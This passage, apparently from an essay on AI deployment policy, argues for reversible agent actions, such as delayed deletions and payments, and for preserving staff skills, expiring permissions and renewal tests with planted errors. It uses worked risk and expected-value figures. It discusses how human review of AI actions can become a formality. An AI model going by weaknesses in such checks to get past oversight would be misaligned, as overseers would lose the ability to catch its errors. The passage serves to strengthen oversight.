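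Developers can also make individual actions reversible. An AI agent might move files to a folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, or hold payments for a day. Suppose such delays let people stop 80 percent of the errors behind the 1 percent yearly risk at the start of this section. The risk would fall to 0.2 percent a year, and the chance of avoiding a final loss for a century would rise from 37 to 82 percent. But a delay helps only if someone checks the actions before it ends, and reviewers who trust the system may let every payment through.

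A bad deployment does less damage if the organisation can still work without the system. In the example, if staff had kept their skills and could take over again, a bad system might lose 5 instead of 30. Deploying now would then have an expected gain of 7 instead of 2, so preserving those skills would be worth up to 5. A pilot would be worth at most 1, because a bad system would do much less harm. Organisations that can easily go back therefore have less reason to delay.

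Whether an early decision is a ban adopted after a bad first month or a permission granted after a good one, an expiry date can stop it from lasting just because nobody reconsiders it. The most important choice is whether people may use the system after that date if nobody acts. The safer default is usually the one whose mistakes are easier to correct. An AI's permission to make large, irreversible payments should end unless someone renews it, while a ban on software that only offers doctors a second opinion could lapse unless regulators find a reason to keep it.

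Renewal can become a formality, especially if the system has caused no visible trouble. A rule could require a new test before each renewal, in which reviewers check work containing planted errors and staff work for a day without the AI. The organisation would then have recent evidence of whether its staff could still catch a failure and carry on without the system.
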